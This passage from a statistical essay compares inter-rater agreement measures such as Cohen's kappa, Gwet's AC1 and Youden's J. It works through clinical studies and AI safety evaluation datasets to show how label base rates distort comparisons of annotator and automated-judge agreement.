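The first experiment has a higher AC1 only because its labels are more skewed. If its raters had label rates of 80% and 50% instead of 60% and 70%, but agreed equally often, its AC1 would still be 0.27.

### How AC1 reverses the effect of skew

Vach and Gerke noticed that 2p(1 − p), which Gwet calls chance agreement, is the *disagreement* to expect from two people who label independently at the same rate. Written to show this, the two coefficients are mirror images when label rates are equal:

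κ = 1 − (observed disagreement) / (expected disagreement)

AC1 = 1 − (observed disagreement) / (expected agreement)

As labels become more skewed, the disagreement expected by chance shrinks and the agreement expected by chance grows. If raw agreement (p_o) stays fixed, kappa therefore falls and AC1 rises. AC1 equals 2p_o − 1 when the average label rate is 50% and approaches p_o as one label disappears. At 95% raw agreement, it must therefore lie between 0.90 and 0.95.

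In Vach and Gerke's example, two raters each label 90% of items positive but never label the same item negative. Kappa is −0.11, while AC1 is 0.76, which would count as "substantial" agreement on the Landis and Koch scale.

Vach and Gerke therefore warn against using the Landis and Koch bands for AC1. The bands describe values of kappa, and AC1 is usually larger, often much larger. If two annotators each flag 5% of responses, AC1 is 0.89 when they have no flags in common, just under 0.90 when their flags are unrelated and 1 when their flags are identical, so every possible result falls in the "almost perfect" band. Vach and Gerke suggest that AC1 might be useful with its own bands, but no single set could work at all label rates, because AC1's lowest possible value varies so much with the label rate.

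Vach and Gerke also answer the claim that AC1 is less biased than kappa. Gwet's 2008 paper compared both coefficients with a "true" value that came from the same model as AC1, so it's unsurprising that AC1 was closer to it. Their warning matters because AC1 has become popular. They report that citations of Gwet's paper rose from 3 in 2010 to 160 in 2021, and that critics have told other researchers to switch from kappa.

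Some users misunderstand the coefficient they are switching to. *Fine-Tuning A Large Language Model for Systematic Review Screening* (2026) describes AC1's chance term as independent of the label rates, but that is true of PABAK, not AC1.

### Evidence from clinical studies

The best-known empirical case for AC1 comes from psychiatry. *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability* (Wongpakaran et al., 2013), which Gwet co-authored, applies both coefficients to diagnoses of 12 personality disorders. The study had 67 patients, but the analysis covered four pairs of raters, and each pair had seen between 8 and 19 patients. Raw agreement ranged from 84% to 100%. Kappa ranged from 0 to 1 (mean 0.82), and AC1 ranged from 0.75 to 1 (mean 0.95).

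AC1 has an advantage over kappa in samples as small as ten patients. In three cases, one rater diagnosed a disorder in one of the ten patients and the other rater diagnosed it in none. Kappa was 0 and AC1 was 0.89. A kappa of 0 suggests a complete failure to agree, even though the raters disagreed about only one patient, whereas AC1 is close to their 90% agreement.

AC1 also had a smaller standard error than kappa. For antisocial personality disorder, two raters each diagnosed 2 of 19 patients, with one patient in common. Kappa was 0.44 with a standard error of 0.33, and AC1 was 0.87 with a standard error of 0.095. But when two raters each diagnose 2 of 19 patients, AC1 can only lie between 0.74 and 1, while kappa can lie between −0.12 and 1. Kappa's standard error is about 3.5 times as large as AC1's, and its range is more than four times as large, so most of the difference in standard error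 here comes from AC1's narrower range.

The study is weaker evidence about prevalence. Wongpakaran and colleagues calculated prevalence as the share of patients whom *both* raters diagnosed. If only one patient is diagnosed, and by only one rater, prevalence and kappa are therefore both zero, which contributes to the reported link between low prevalence and low kappa. In ten of the 48 comparisons, neither rater diagnosed anyone. Kappa is undefined then, but the paper lists it as 1.

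Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017) go further in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, suggesting that AC1 might always be appropriate. Three evaluators classified 57 clinical trials by whether they had randomised individuals or whole communities. The reported agreement was 84%, with a kappa of 0.04 and an AC1 of 0.88. AC1 can never exceed the raw agreement it is calculated from, so the 84% must be the share of trials on which all three evaluators agreed. Agreement between pairs was then 89.5%, which reproduces the published AC1.

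The three evaluators used the label "community" 4, 0 and 6 times. These ten labels fell on nine trials, so only one trial got the label from two evaluators. The kappa of 0.04 is therefore the better guide for anyone who needs to find the community trials. AC1 was 0.78 on the related task of recognising the less common trial designs, yet Zec and colleagues say the evaluators lacked the expertise to do this.

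### AC1 in papers about language models

Researchers who work with language models now choose AC1 for much the same reasons. Mohtadi and Demartini (2026), in *Query-Document Dense Vectors for LLM Relevance Judgment Bias Analysis*, used it to compare human and automated judgements of whether a document answers a search query. Only 27% of the pairs in one dataset and 15% in the other were relevant. They grouped similar pairs into clusters and flagged queries as prone to bias if their AC1 varied a lot between clusters. AC1 would vary somewhat even without bias, because the base rate alone changes it from 0.64 to 0.78 for annotators as accurate as the balanced pair. This objection applies much less to their most extreme criterion, a change from above 0.8 to below 0.2.

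*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), a study of protests about the withdrawal of GPT-4o, had two coders check 1,482 posts for each of ten themes. Averaged across themes, raw agreement was 94.9%, AC1 was 0.93, and kappa and alpha were both about 0.51. The researchers say that AC1 better reflects the underlying reliability of the rarest themes. If a single theme had that average agreement and kappa, and both coders used it equally often, each would have applied it to about 5.5% of posts. Two coders who each applied it to a random 5.5% of posts would be expected to have an AC1 of about 0.88 and a kappa of about 0. The actual coders did much better than chance, which kappa shows more clearly than AC1.

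The contrast is sharper in *AnyGroundBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that locate things in videos. A second annotator repeated quality-control decisions, most of which were "acceptable". AC1 was 0.879 overall, and the researchers called the decisions "highly reliable", using the Landis and Koch bands. The published agreement and AC1 figures for all five domains fit 100 decisions per domain, and on that assumption the counts can be worked out:

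| Domain | AC1 | Disagreements | Rejected by both annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sports | 0.947 | 5 | 0 |
| Industry | 0.922 | 7 | 2 |
| Animal | 0.885 | 10 | 2 |
| Public security | 0.843 | 13 | 3 |
| Surgery | 0.782 | 17 | 4 |

These counts also reproduce the overall AC1, although they give an overall agreement of 89.6% rather than the published 91%. When one annotator rejected an item, the other did so only 30% of the time. Kappa for all 500 decisions would be between 0.24 and 0.27. Sports has the highest AC1, but the annotators never rejected the same item there.

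The same check is worth making before dismissing a low kappa. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), two annotators scored summaries of legal reasoning. On one dimension they gave identical scores 78.6% of the time, but weighted kappa was −0.11. The researchers prefer AC2, the version of AC1 for ordered scores, and note that nearly all scores were 4 or 5. If the annotators used only those two scores on this dimension, a kappa of −0.11 means they never both gave the less common score to the same summary.

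AC1 is convenient when there are no positives, because it remains defined when both raters give every item the same label. *ragR* (2026), a software package for testing systems that look up documents, reports it beside kappa partly for this reason. If every attack on a well-defended model fails and both annotators say so, AC1 is 1. That result accurately records their agreement, but it provides no evidence that they would recognise a successful attack.

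### Long lists of labels

Both S and AC1 can rise simply because a taxonomy has more labels. For K labels, AC1's chance agreement is the sum of p_k(1 − p_k) over all labels, divided by K − 1. Suppose a harm taxonomy has 12 labels, but two annotators use only two of them, choose between those at random, and agree on half the items. Kappa is 0, but S is 0.45 and AC1 is 0.48, because the ten unused labels lower chance agreement in both formulas.

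Menzner and Leidner show the same effect when annotators can give an item several labels at once. In their worked example, three people marked four news sentences for 31 types of bias and never used 20 of the types. Removing those 20 lowered AC1 from 0.90 to 0.65 and PABAK from 0.83 to 0.52, while the Scott-Fleiss-style coefficient stayed at 0.23. Four sentences are too few to judge the annotators, but the arithmetic would be the same in a large dataset.

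Menzner and Leidner also show that an overall score for several labels is a weighted average of the scores for each label, with weights that depend on the coefficient. For the Scott and Fleiss type, the weight is 2p(1 − p), where p is how often the label is used, so a label used 30% of the time counts about 21 times as much as one used 1% of the time. Overall alpha can therefore be high even when annotators label the rarest harms almost at random. AC1 gives rare labels more weight than common ones, but the AC1 for a rare label is high almost automatically. They advise researchers to choose the main coefficient in advance, instead of picking the most flattering one, and to publish results for each label.

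### Quantity and allocation disagreement

Another approach is to stop correcting for chance and describe the disagreements directly. Robert Pontius and Marco Millones proposed this in 2011 for comparing maps. Quantity disagreement is the difference between the annotators' label rates, |p1 − p2|. Allocation disagreement is the rest, and it consists of disagreements that cancel out in the totals. If annotator 1 alone flags a share *b* of the items and annotator 2 alone flags a share *c*, then

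quantity disagreement = |b − c|

allocation disagreement = 2 × the smaller of b and c

Quantity disagreement and allocation disagreement add up to 1 − p_o. In *SalamahBench*, for example, Qwen3Guard had 67 misses and 153 false alarms on the 1,440 test responses. It flagged too many responses overall, which gives a quantity disagreement of 6.0%, and the remaining errors give an allocation disagreement of 9.3%.

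Reporting quantity disagreement and allocation disagreement separately is more informative than reporting one coefficient, but both are shares of all items, so they have the same weakness as raw agreement. In each of our examples with 95% agreement, quantity disagreement is zero and allocation disagreement is 5%. That 5% is a small error when annotators flag half the responses but a very large one when they flag 3%.

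The mix of disagreements also changes with the base rate. Suppose two annotators both have a sensitivity of 0.7, but their specificities are 0.98 and 0.96. When half the responses are harmful, they disagree on 24% of responses, and the gap between their rates of harmful labels accounts for 4% of those disagreements. At a base rate of 1%, they disagree on 6% of responses, and the gap accounts for 32% of those disagreements. A reader might conclude that differences in strictness had become a bigger problem, even though neither annotator's sensitivity or specificity had changed.

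### Youden's J and balanced accuracy

If researchers have reference labels they trust, they can measure accuracy directly with Youden's J or balanced accuracy. Youden's J is Se + Sp − 1, which appeared in the formula linking kappa to accuracy. Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity, or (J + 1)/2, so it ranks annotators in the same order as J. At every base rate, J is 0.80 for the balanced pair and 0.68 for the cautious pair.

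J also equals the kappa between an annotator and the reference when half the items are truly positive. The adjusted kappas given earlier for Llama Guard 4 at a 50% base rate are therefore values of J.

Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, recommend these measures for automated judges. They argue that kappa and alpha measure the wrong thing when the truth is known, since the aim is then to match the truth and not another annotator. Their positive argument starts from what judges are for. If a model's true rate of violations is b, a judge will report a rate of

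Se × b + (1 − Sp)(1 − b)

When two models differ in their true rates, the reported difference is therefore J times the true difference. If a judge has a J of 0.6, a true gap of ten percentage points becomes a reported gap of six.

In one published example, two judges labelled 1,000 responses, of which 8.3% were violations. The kappa, PABAK and AC1 values below are calculated from the example's counts.

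| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 0.76 | 0.57 |
| Specificity | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| Kappa with the reference | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| PABAK | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| AC1 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| Youden's J | 0.61 | 0.49 |

Judge B, which misses 43% of violations, scores higher than judge A on every agreement coefficient. Judge A scores higher on J, and Collot and colleagues regard A as the correct choice.

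That conclusion is too strong, because false alarms also add random variation to the reported rates, which makes models harder to compare. When the difference between models is small, a judge's usefulness for comparing them depends on J divided by the standard deviation of its labels, √(p(1 − p)), where p is the fraction of items it flags. At a base rate of 8.3%, this ratio is 1.55 for judge A and 1.53 for judge B, so they are almost equally useful.

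When harm is rarer, the judge with the higher J can be clearly worse at detecting small differences between models. At a base rate of 1%, a judge with the balanced pair's accuracy would need about 2.7 times as many responses to detect the same small difference as a judge with the cautious pair's accuracy. For two independent annotators of equal accuracy, kappa equals b(1 − b) times the square of the ratio of J to the standard deviation of an annotator's labels. At a fixed base rate, kappa therefore ranks annotators by how well their labels reveal small differences, and it ranks these two judges correctly.

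Collot and colleagues tested J, in the form of balanced accuracy, in 100,000 simulated scenarios, each with three judges and five models. Balanced accuracy picked the judge that ranked the models best 75% of the time, compared with 68% for ordinary accuracy and 62% for F1, which is positive agreement with the reference. They did not test kappa. They also drew sensitivities and false-alarm rates at random between 0 and 1, so half the simulated judges were worse than guessing, and the simulation does not represent a choice between two decent judges for a rare harm.

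J depends on accurate reference labels. If researchers treat one annotator's labels as the truth and calculate J for another who flags equally often, the result is exactly kappa. At a base rate of 1%, the balanced annotators would each have a J of 0.80 against the truth but 0.07 against each other. *Measuring the reliability of clinical data* explains that researchers can't estimate the error rates with only two fallible observers, and argues for using three.

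The items must also be comparable. Qwen3Guard's J is 0.71 on the *SalamahBench* test sample but about 0.49 in the earlier rough projection to the full collection. Collot and colleagues add that a judge may make different errors on different models' responses, for instance by favouring those from a related model. A J measured on one model's responses would then not apply to another's, even if both models were tested on the same prompts.

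### What each figure can compare across tasks

| Figure | What it can compare | What it cannot compare |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement, PABAK | How often two annotators give the same label | Ability to find a rare label; overall accuracy, unless annotators are equally accurate on both labels |
| Bennett's S | Agreement on tasks with different numbers of labels, if annotators really use all of them | Tasks where many labels go unused |
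| AC1 | Little that raw agreement doesn't already show | Skilled and unrelated labelling when a label is rare |
| Kappa, Scott's pi, Fleiss' kappa, Krippendorff's alpha | How well labels separate the items in each task's own population | Annotators' accuracy, if base rates differ |
| Kappa divided by its ceiling | How far the stricter annotator's flags fall within the other's, beyond chance | Total disagreement, because it leaves out the label-rate gap |
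| Positive agreement | How likely a second annotator is to confirm a flag | Skill, because the level expected by chance rises with the label rate |
| Quantity and allocation disagreement | How many disagreements come from different label rates and how many from different choices of items | How serious the disagreement is for a rare label |
| Youden's J, balanced accuracy | Accuracy against a trusted reference, if the items are similarly hard | Agreement between fallible annotators; the share of flags that are correct |

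## How should agreement on two safety tasks be compared?

The safest way to compare agreement on two safety tasks is to start with the full tables of labels and leave the kappas until last:

1. Get the counts for both tasks: how many items both annotators labelled positive, how many only one of them did, and how many neither did.
2. Check that the tasks match in the number of labels, the cutoffs on any rating scale and the number of annotators behind each label.
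3. Compare the label rates, and the gap between the annotators on each task.
4. Compare positive agreement and negative agreement.
5. Compare the kappas, with intervals. If the base rates differ, adjust both kappas to a common one first.

A mismatch at the second step can be enough to make the comparison misleading. In *What Counts as Attack Success*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) ran eight automated evaluators on the same model outputs. One of the researchers labelled 1,040 responses to an automated attack and counted 48 successes. One evaluator, which rated responses from 1 to 5, had a kappa of 0.65 with the human labels when a rating of 3 or more counted as success, but 0.31 when only a 5 did. With the stricter cutoff, it counted 1.3% of responses as successes, while the human counted 4.6%, so kappa could not have exceeded about 0.4.

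The number of annotators affects agreement because a majority vote varies less than one person's label. In *BabelSafe* (2026), a multilingual safety benchmark, individual annotators matched the benchmark's labels for model responses 72.6% of the time, compared with 82.7% for the majority vote of ten annotators.

### Four evaluators on the same responses

Wan and colleagues report how many human-labelled successes four evaluators missed and how many extra responses they flagged, which is enough to rebuild the full tables. The last three columns are calculated:

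| Evaluator | Both say success | Only the human | Only the evaluator | Evaluator's label rate | Positive agreement | Kappa (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 45 | 3 | 20 | 6.3% | 80% | 0.79 (0.70–0.87) |
| Refusal-phrase matching | 41 | 7 | 27 | 6.5% | 71% | 0.69 (0.59–0.79) |
| HarmBench classifier | 27 | 21 | 6 | 3.2% | 67% | 0.65 (0.53–0.78) |
| OpenAI Moderation | 13 | 35 | 45 | 5.6% | 25% | 0.21 (0.09–0.32) |

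Refusal-phrase matching and the HarmBench classifier have similar kappas, but their label rates show that they err in opposite directions. Phrase matching overstates how often the attack works because it counts any response without a refusal as a success, while the HarmBench classifier misses almost half of the successes.

Label rates are not enough to compare agreement either. OpenAI Moderation's rate is the closest of the four evaluators' to the human's 4.6%, but most of the responses it flags are ones the human did not flag. Only positive agreement and kappa show this. Negative agreement is between 96% and 99% for all four evaluators, so it barely separates them.

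### What one table can't reveal

When two tasks have different base rates, we can compare their kappas by calculating what each would be at the same base rate. This requires the formula linking kappa to accuracy and the annotators' sensitivity and specificity.

A single table of two annotators' labels isn't enough to determine their sensitivity, their specificity and the base rate. If both annotators have the same sensitivity and specificity, there are three unknowns, but the table gives only two independent numbers, the rate at which they flag items and the share of items they both flag. If each annotator may have a different sensitivity and specificity, there are five unknowns and the table gives three numbers.

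Researchers can get the missing information from trusted labels for some of the items. As with Youden's J, these labels need to be accurate, and Walter and Irwig warn against assuming that even a senior clinician's diagnosis is always right. Researchers can also add a third annotator, which gives seven numbers for estimating seven unknowns. The earlier estimates for scam tweets used this method.

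The remaining option is to have the same two annotators label items from a second population with a different base rate. Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, showed that two such tables supply six numbers for six unknowns: two sensitivities, two specificities and two base rates. Their example uses two skin tests for tuberculosis, the Mantoux and the Tine:

| | Both positive | Only Mantoux | Only Tine | Both negative | Raw agreement | Kappa |
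|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School district | 14 | 4 | 9 | 528 | 97.7% | 0.67 |
| Sanatorium | 887 | 31 | 37 | 367 | 94.9% | 0.88 |

The last two columns are calculated. Hui and Walter estimated that 2.7% of the people in the school district and 71.7% of those in the sanatorium were infected. They estimated a sensitivity of 96.6% and a specificity of 99.3% for the Mantoux test, and 96.9% and 98.4% for the Tine test. With these error rates, kappa would be 0.91 in a population where half the people were infected. The same error rates can therefore produce a kappa of 0.67 in the school district and 0.88 in the sanatorium.

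The method assumes that each test is equally accurate in both populations. This can't be checked with two tables, because a model with six unknowns will usually fit six numbers exactly. Hui and Walter had some outside evidence for their estimates. Among 362 patients with tuberculosis confirmed by culture, the tests had missed 3.0% and 3.3% of cases, close to the model's estimates of 3.4% and 3.1%. This supports the estimated sensitivities but doesn't test the specificities.

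### When the assumptions fail

The two populations must also have clearly different base rates. In *Sensitivity and specificity of human point-of-care circulating cathodic antigen (POC-CCA) test*, a study of a parasitic disease in African livestock, the researchers planned to use slaughtered and live animals as the two populations. But infection was about equally common in both, so they merged the groups and relied on prior estimates of one test's accuracy.

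The responses that Wan and colleagues labelled would be unsuitable for this comparison for two reasons. They came from two language models, but the attack's success rates on the two were too similar, at 4.2% and 5.0%. The HarmBench classifier's accuracy also differed between the models. It found 17 of the 22 successes against Llama 2 but only 10 of the 26 against Llama 3, mostly because it missed fake news and fake reviews.

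The annotators' errors must also be independent. Hui and Walter thought this reasonable for tests that work in unrelated ways, such as an X-ray and a blood test, though their own example used two skin tests. Two judges built on the same language model are more like the two skin tests. Torrance (1994) studied linked errors in *Latent Class Analysis of Diagnostic Tests*. When two annotators share mistakes, they appear more accurate than they are, and an independent third annotator appears less accurate.

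More populations can help. *Determination of the Diagnostic Performance of Laboratory Tests*, a study of coronavirus tests, used three, which give nine numbers for seven unknowns, and its model includes two terms for shared errors. But the estimates can require a lot of data. In simulations for a cattle tuberculosis test, *Evaluating Diagnostic Tests With Near-Perfect Specificity* found that estimating a sensitivity of 70% to within about five percentage points would take 50,000 samples.

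### Moving a red-team kappa to a lower base rate

Most published kappas come without this extra information, so adjusting them means guessing. For example, Ganguli and colleagues reported a kappa of 0.49 for whether attacks succeeded. For illustration, we could assume that 35% of the attacks truly succeeded, that all four raters were equally accurate on successes and failures (Se = Sp), and that they made mistakes independently.

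With J for Se + Sp − 1, the label rate is 0.5 − 0.15J, and the formula for kappa becomes

0.49 = 0.2275J² / (0.25 − 0.0225J²)

This gives J = 0.72 and an accuracy of (1 + J)/2 = 0.86. Raters with that accuracy would have a kappa of 0.17 at a base rate of 5% and 0.04 at 1%.

These figures depend heavily on the assumptions. Every row below reproduces the published 0.49:

| Assumptions | Sensitivity | Specificity | Kappa at 5% | Kappa at 1% |
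|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35% succeeded, equal accuracy on both labels | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.17 | 0.04 |
| 20% succeeded, equal accuracy on both labels | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.22 | 0.06 |
| 35% succeeded, few false alarms | 0.65 | 0.98 | 0.38 | 0.15 |
| 35% succeeded, few misses | 0.98 | 0.75 | 0.13 | 0.03 |
| 35% succeeded, half the transcripts are ambiguous | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.37 | 0.34 |

In the last row, half of the successes and half of the failures are ambiguous. The raters are always right about the clear transcripts and flip a coin on the ambiguous ones. Kappa drops much less in this case, as it did with the shared borderline items earlier.

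The assumed success rate has little effect on the results, which depend more on how often the raters raise false alarms and whether they struggle with the same transcripts. A count of how many transcripts received zero, one, two, three or four "success" labels would have ruled out some of these rows.

A simpler adjustment rebalances the table while keeping raw agreement fixed. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* does this for 60 eyes on which two examiners agreed 88% of the time, and kappa rises from 0.18 to 0.77. As a prediction for a balanced sample, this has the same weakness as PABAK, because raw agreement would generally stay at 88% only if the examiners were equally accurate on both labels.

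### Weighting an enriched sample back to ordinary traffic

If researchers oversampled suspicious items but recorded how they chose them, they can estimate kappa for ordinary traffic without an accuracy model by weighting the counts to correct for the oversampling.

Suppose a filter flags 2,000 of 100,000 responses. Two annotators label 500 responses drawn at random from the flagged ones and 500 from the other 98,000. Each flagged response in the sample then stands for 4 responses, and each unflagged one for 196. The disagreements in this example split evenly between the annotators:

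| | Both say harmful | Only one does | Neither does | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sample of flagged responses | 200 | 60 | 240 | 0.76 |
| Sample of unflagged responses | 2 | 6 | 492 | 0.39 |
| Both samples, unweighted | 202 | 66 | 732 | 0.82 |
| Both samples, weighted to 100,000 | 1,192 | 1,416 | 97,392 | 0.62 |

The unweighted kappa for the combined samples is 0.82, higher than for either sample alone, because combining them adds an easy distinction between mostly harmless responses and often harmful ones. Weighting the samples by traffic lowers kappa to 0.62 and positive agreement from 86% to 63%. The weights have to be applied to the counts, because averaging the two samples' kappas in proportion to traffic would incorrectly give 0.40.

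This method gives a few unflagged responses a large influence on the weighted kappa. Two fewer disagreements among them would raise it to 0.69, and two more would lower it to 0.56. Labelling more unflagged responses would improve the estimate more than labelling more flagged ones.

Weighting also requires every response in the traffic to have a known chance of selection, which hand-made test items don't have. *BabelSafe*'s responses, for example, were written to lie close to the boundary of a safety policy, so no weights can turn them into a sample of ordinary traffic. People matched the benchmark's labels less often on these responses than on its basic queries (88.1%).

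### Ten positives in 500 items

At a base rate of 2%, a sample of 500 responses contains only about ten harmful ones. If two annotators each flag ten responses, seven of them in common, they disagree on six and kappa is 0.69.

*Large-Sample Variance of Fleiss Generalized Kappa* (Gwet, 2020) gives a standard error formula that also works for Cohen's kappa when the label rates are equal. Here the standard error is 0.119, so the 95% interval runs from 0.46 to 0.93. If the annotators had reached the same kappa on 500 evenly split responses, the interval would be 0.63 to 0.76.

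When a label is rare, Gwet's formula reduces to approximately

standard error ≈ √(A × D × (A + D)) / (2m²)

where A is the number of items both annotators flag, D is the number they disagree on, and m is the average number each flags. The total number of items doesn't appear. Five hundred more harmless responses that nobody flags would leave the interval almost unchanged.

The bootstrap is an alternative that needs no formula. A computer draws 500 responses at random from the original 500, with replacement, keeping each response's labels together. It calculates kappa, repeats this a thousand times or more, and takes the range containing the middle 95% of the results. Zapf, Castell and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring inter-rater reliability for nominal data*, recommend this for Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha after testing it in 81 simulated scenarios. But every label in their simulations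 had a probability of at least 10%, so the results don't show how well the bootstrap works with ten positives in 500.

Gwet and Zapf et al. both warn against a 1979 variance formula for Fleiss' kappa that statistical software has often used. The formula is valid only for testing whether agreement is zero. In Gwet's simulation, 95% confidence intervals based on it contained the true value only 56% to 60% of the time.

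The bootstrap should also resample related items as a group. *Visible AI assistant outputs in psychosocial risk management*, a benchmark of AI assistants, resampled whole conversations because ratings within a conversation aren't independent. For the same reason, a safety data set with many responses to each prompt should be resampled by prompt.

A confidence interval can change how we read a low kappa. *Gold vs. Translation* (2026), a study of translated benchmarks, reports a Fleiss' kappa of 0.25 for labels on which pairs of annotators agreed 89% of the time. The bootstrap interval includes zero, so we can't tell from those labels whether the annotators did better than chance on the rare category.

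### Can researchers plan the sample size?

AgreeStat's *Cohen's Kappa Paradoxes Make Sample Size Calculation Impossible* argues that kappas can't be compared across tasks with different base rates. With two annotators, some pattern of labels gives kappa a standard error above 0.31, no matter how many items they label.

When positive labels are rare and the annotators agree on one positive and disagree on one other item, the standard error of kappa is approximately √2/4.5 = 0.314, whether the sample has 200 items or 200,000.

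The comparison is still possible, because this problem arises only when there are almost no positives. Researchers can set a target number of positives rather than items. To halve the standard error in the example with ten flags each, the annotators would need about 40 flags each, which takes about 2,000 responses at a base rate of 2%. If that is too many, researchers can oversample likely positives and weight the counts to correct for it.

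### Testing whether two kappas differ

For two independent sets of items, a simple test divides the difference between the kappas by the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. A result above 1.96 is significant at the 5% level. If both kappas have a standard error of 0.119, they must differ by about 0.33 for the difference to be significant.

Statisticians have developed tests of whether the kappas from several sets are all equal, and Albayrak's *Package 'kaphom'* provides software for them. Honda and Ohyama developed a similar test for AC1. In their simulations, it rarely found a difference when there was none, but it had little power in small samples. With two groups of 20 evenly split items, it detected the difference between AC1 values of 0.1 and 0.5 only 24% of the time.

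If both kappas come from the same items, they aren't independent. *Testing the equality of two dependent kappa statistics* (Donner, 2000) covers this case for two annotators and two labels. Researchers can also bootstrap the difference by calculating both kappas from each resample. This would be the right way to compare Llama Guard 3 with refusal-phrase matching, whose separate intervals overlap.

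These tests check whether the coefficients are equal, but coefficients can differ even when the annotators are equally good. In the tuberculosis tables, kappas of 0.67 and 0.88 differ significantly by the simple test (z = 2.4), yet Hui and Walter's model fits both tables with a single set of error rates. When base rates differ, a significant difference between kappas may reflect only the difference in base rates.

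### What a pass mark of 0.60 demands

Some researchers avoid comparisons and require every kappa to reach a fixed value. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (Anyanwu, Lemofouet and colleagues, 2026) tested six models with harmful prompts in English, Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin. Two native speakers per language labelled the responses, and the study required a kappa of at least 0.60.

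The standard this sets depends on how common the label is. In the next table, the agreement columns assume that both annotators label the given share of items positive. The accuracy column assumes that this share is truly positive and that the annotators are equally accurate on both labels and make independent errors.

| Share of positives | Raw agreement needed | Positive agreement needed | Accuracy needed |
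|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80.0% | 80% | 89% |
| 20% | 87.2% | 68% | 92% |
| 10% | 92.8% | 64% | 95% |
| 5% | 96.2% | 62% | 97% |
| 1% | 99.2% | 60% | 99.4% |

A fixed kappa pass mark requires far higher accuracy when positives are rare. Annotators can pass with 11 mistakes per 100 items on an evenly split task, but must make fewer than one per 100 when 1% of items are positive. However, the pass mark requires less positive agreement when positives are rare, since annotators can pass even if a colleague would reject two in five of their flags.

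All the kappas in the study met the pass mark, ranging from 0.64 to 1.00. The kappa for whether the model Qwen3 32B gave harmful responses in Yoruba was 0.66. The model seldom understood the prompts, and only about 1% of its responses were harmful. With 120 responses per model and language, the published figures fit one response that both annotators called harmful, one that they disagreed on and 118 that neither flagged. One more disagreement would have lowered kappa to 0.49, below the pass mark. This pattern also has the largest possible standard error, so the result is almost no evidence of how well the annotators recognise harm in Yoruba.

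Zapf and colleagues suggest a stricter rule, that reliability should count as above 0.6 only if the lower end of the interval is above 0.6. The annotators with seven flags in common would fail, because their interval starts at 0.46. This rule guards against lucky results in small samples, but it still sets a different standard at each base rate, as does a higher pass mark. *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* notes that many texts recommend at least 0.80, which means 98.1% raw agreement at a label rate of 5%.

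### What to report

A reader can carry out most of these comparisons if a paper gives:

- the full table of counts for each label, or, with more than two annotators, the number of items by how many positive labels they received
- where the items came from, and each group's chance of selection if the sample was enriched
- the labelling instructions and any cutoff, plus the prompt and model version for an automated judge
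- how many annotators labelled each item, what relevant experience they had, and whether they worked independently
- label rates, positive and negative agreement, and kappa with an interval, all calculated before the annotators discussed or settled their disagreements.

Much of this follows existing guidance. Medical researchers published the Guidelines for Reporting Reliability and Agreement Studies (GRRAS) in 2011. The checklist, reproduced in *Handheld Dynamometer for Hamstring Strength Test Using Two Different Hand Placements/Methods*, covers how researchers sampled the items, whether the ratings were independent and how uncertain the estimates are. *Development of a diagnostic test set to assess agreement in breast pathology* proposes additions for specially assembled test sets, because the choice of cases can bias the results. For language data, James recommends that researchers report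 intervals, the prevalence of each label and how annotators were assigned. Wan and colleagues advise publishing an automated judge's prompt, version and cutoff.

*Developments in the field of reliability and agreement studies* (Pittelkow, Mönch and colleagues, 2026) describes the literature review for an update to the GRRAS guidelines that is now under way. The review covers health, psychology and education and excludes data on the reliability of automated systems, so the new guidelines may offer little help with AI judges.
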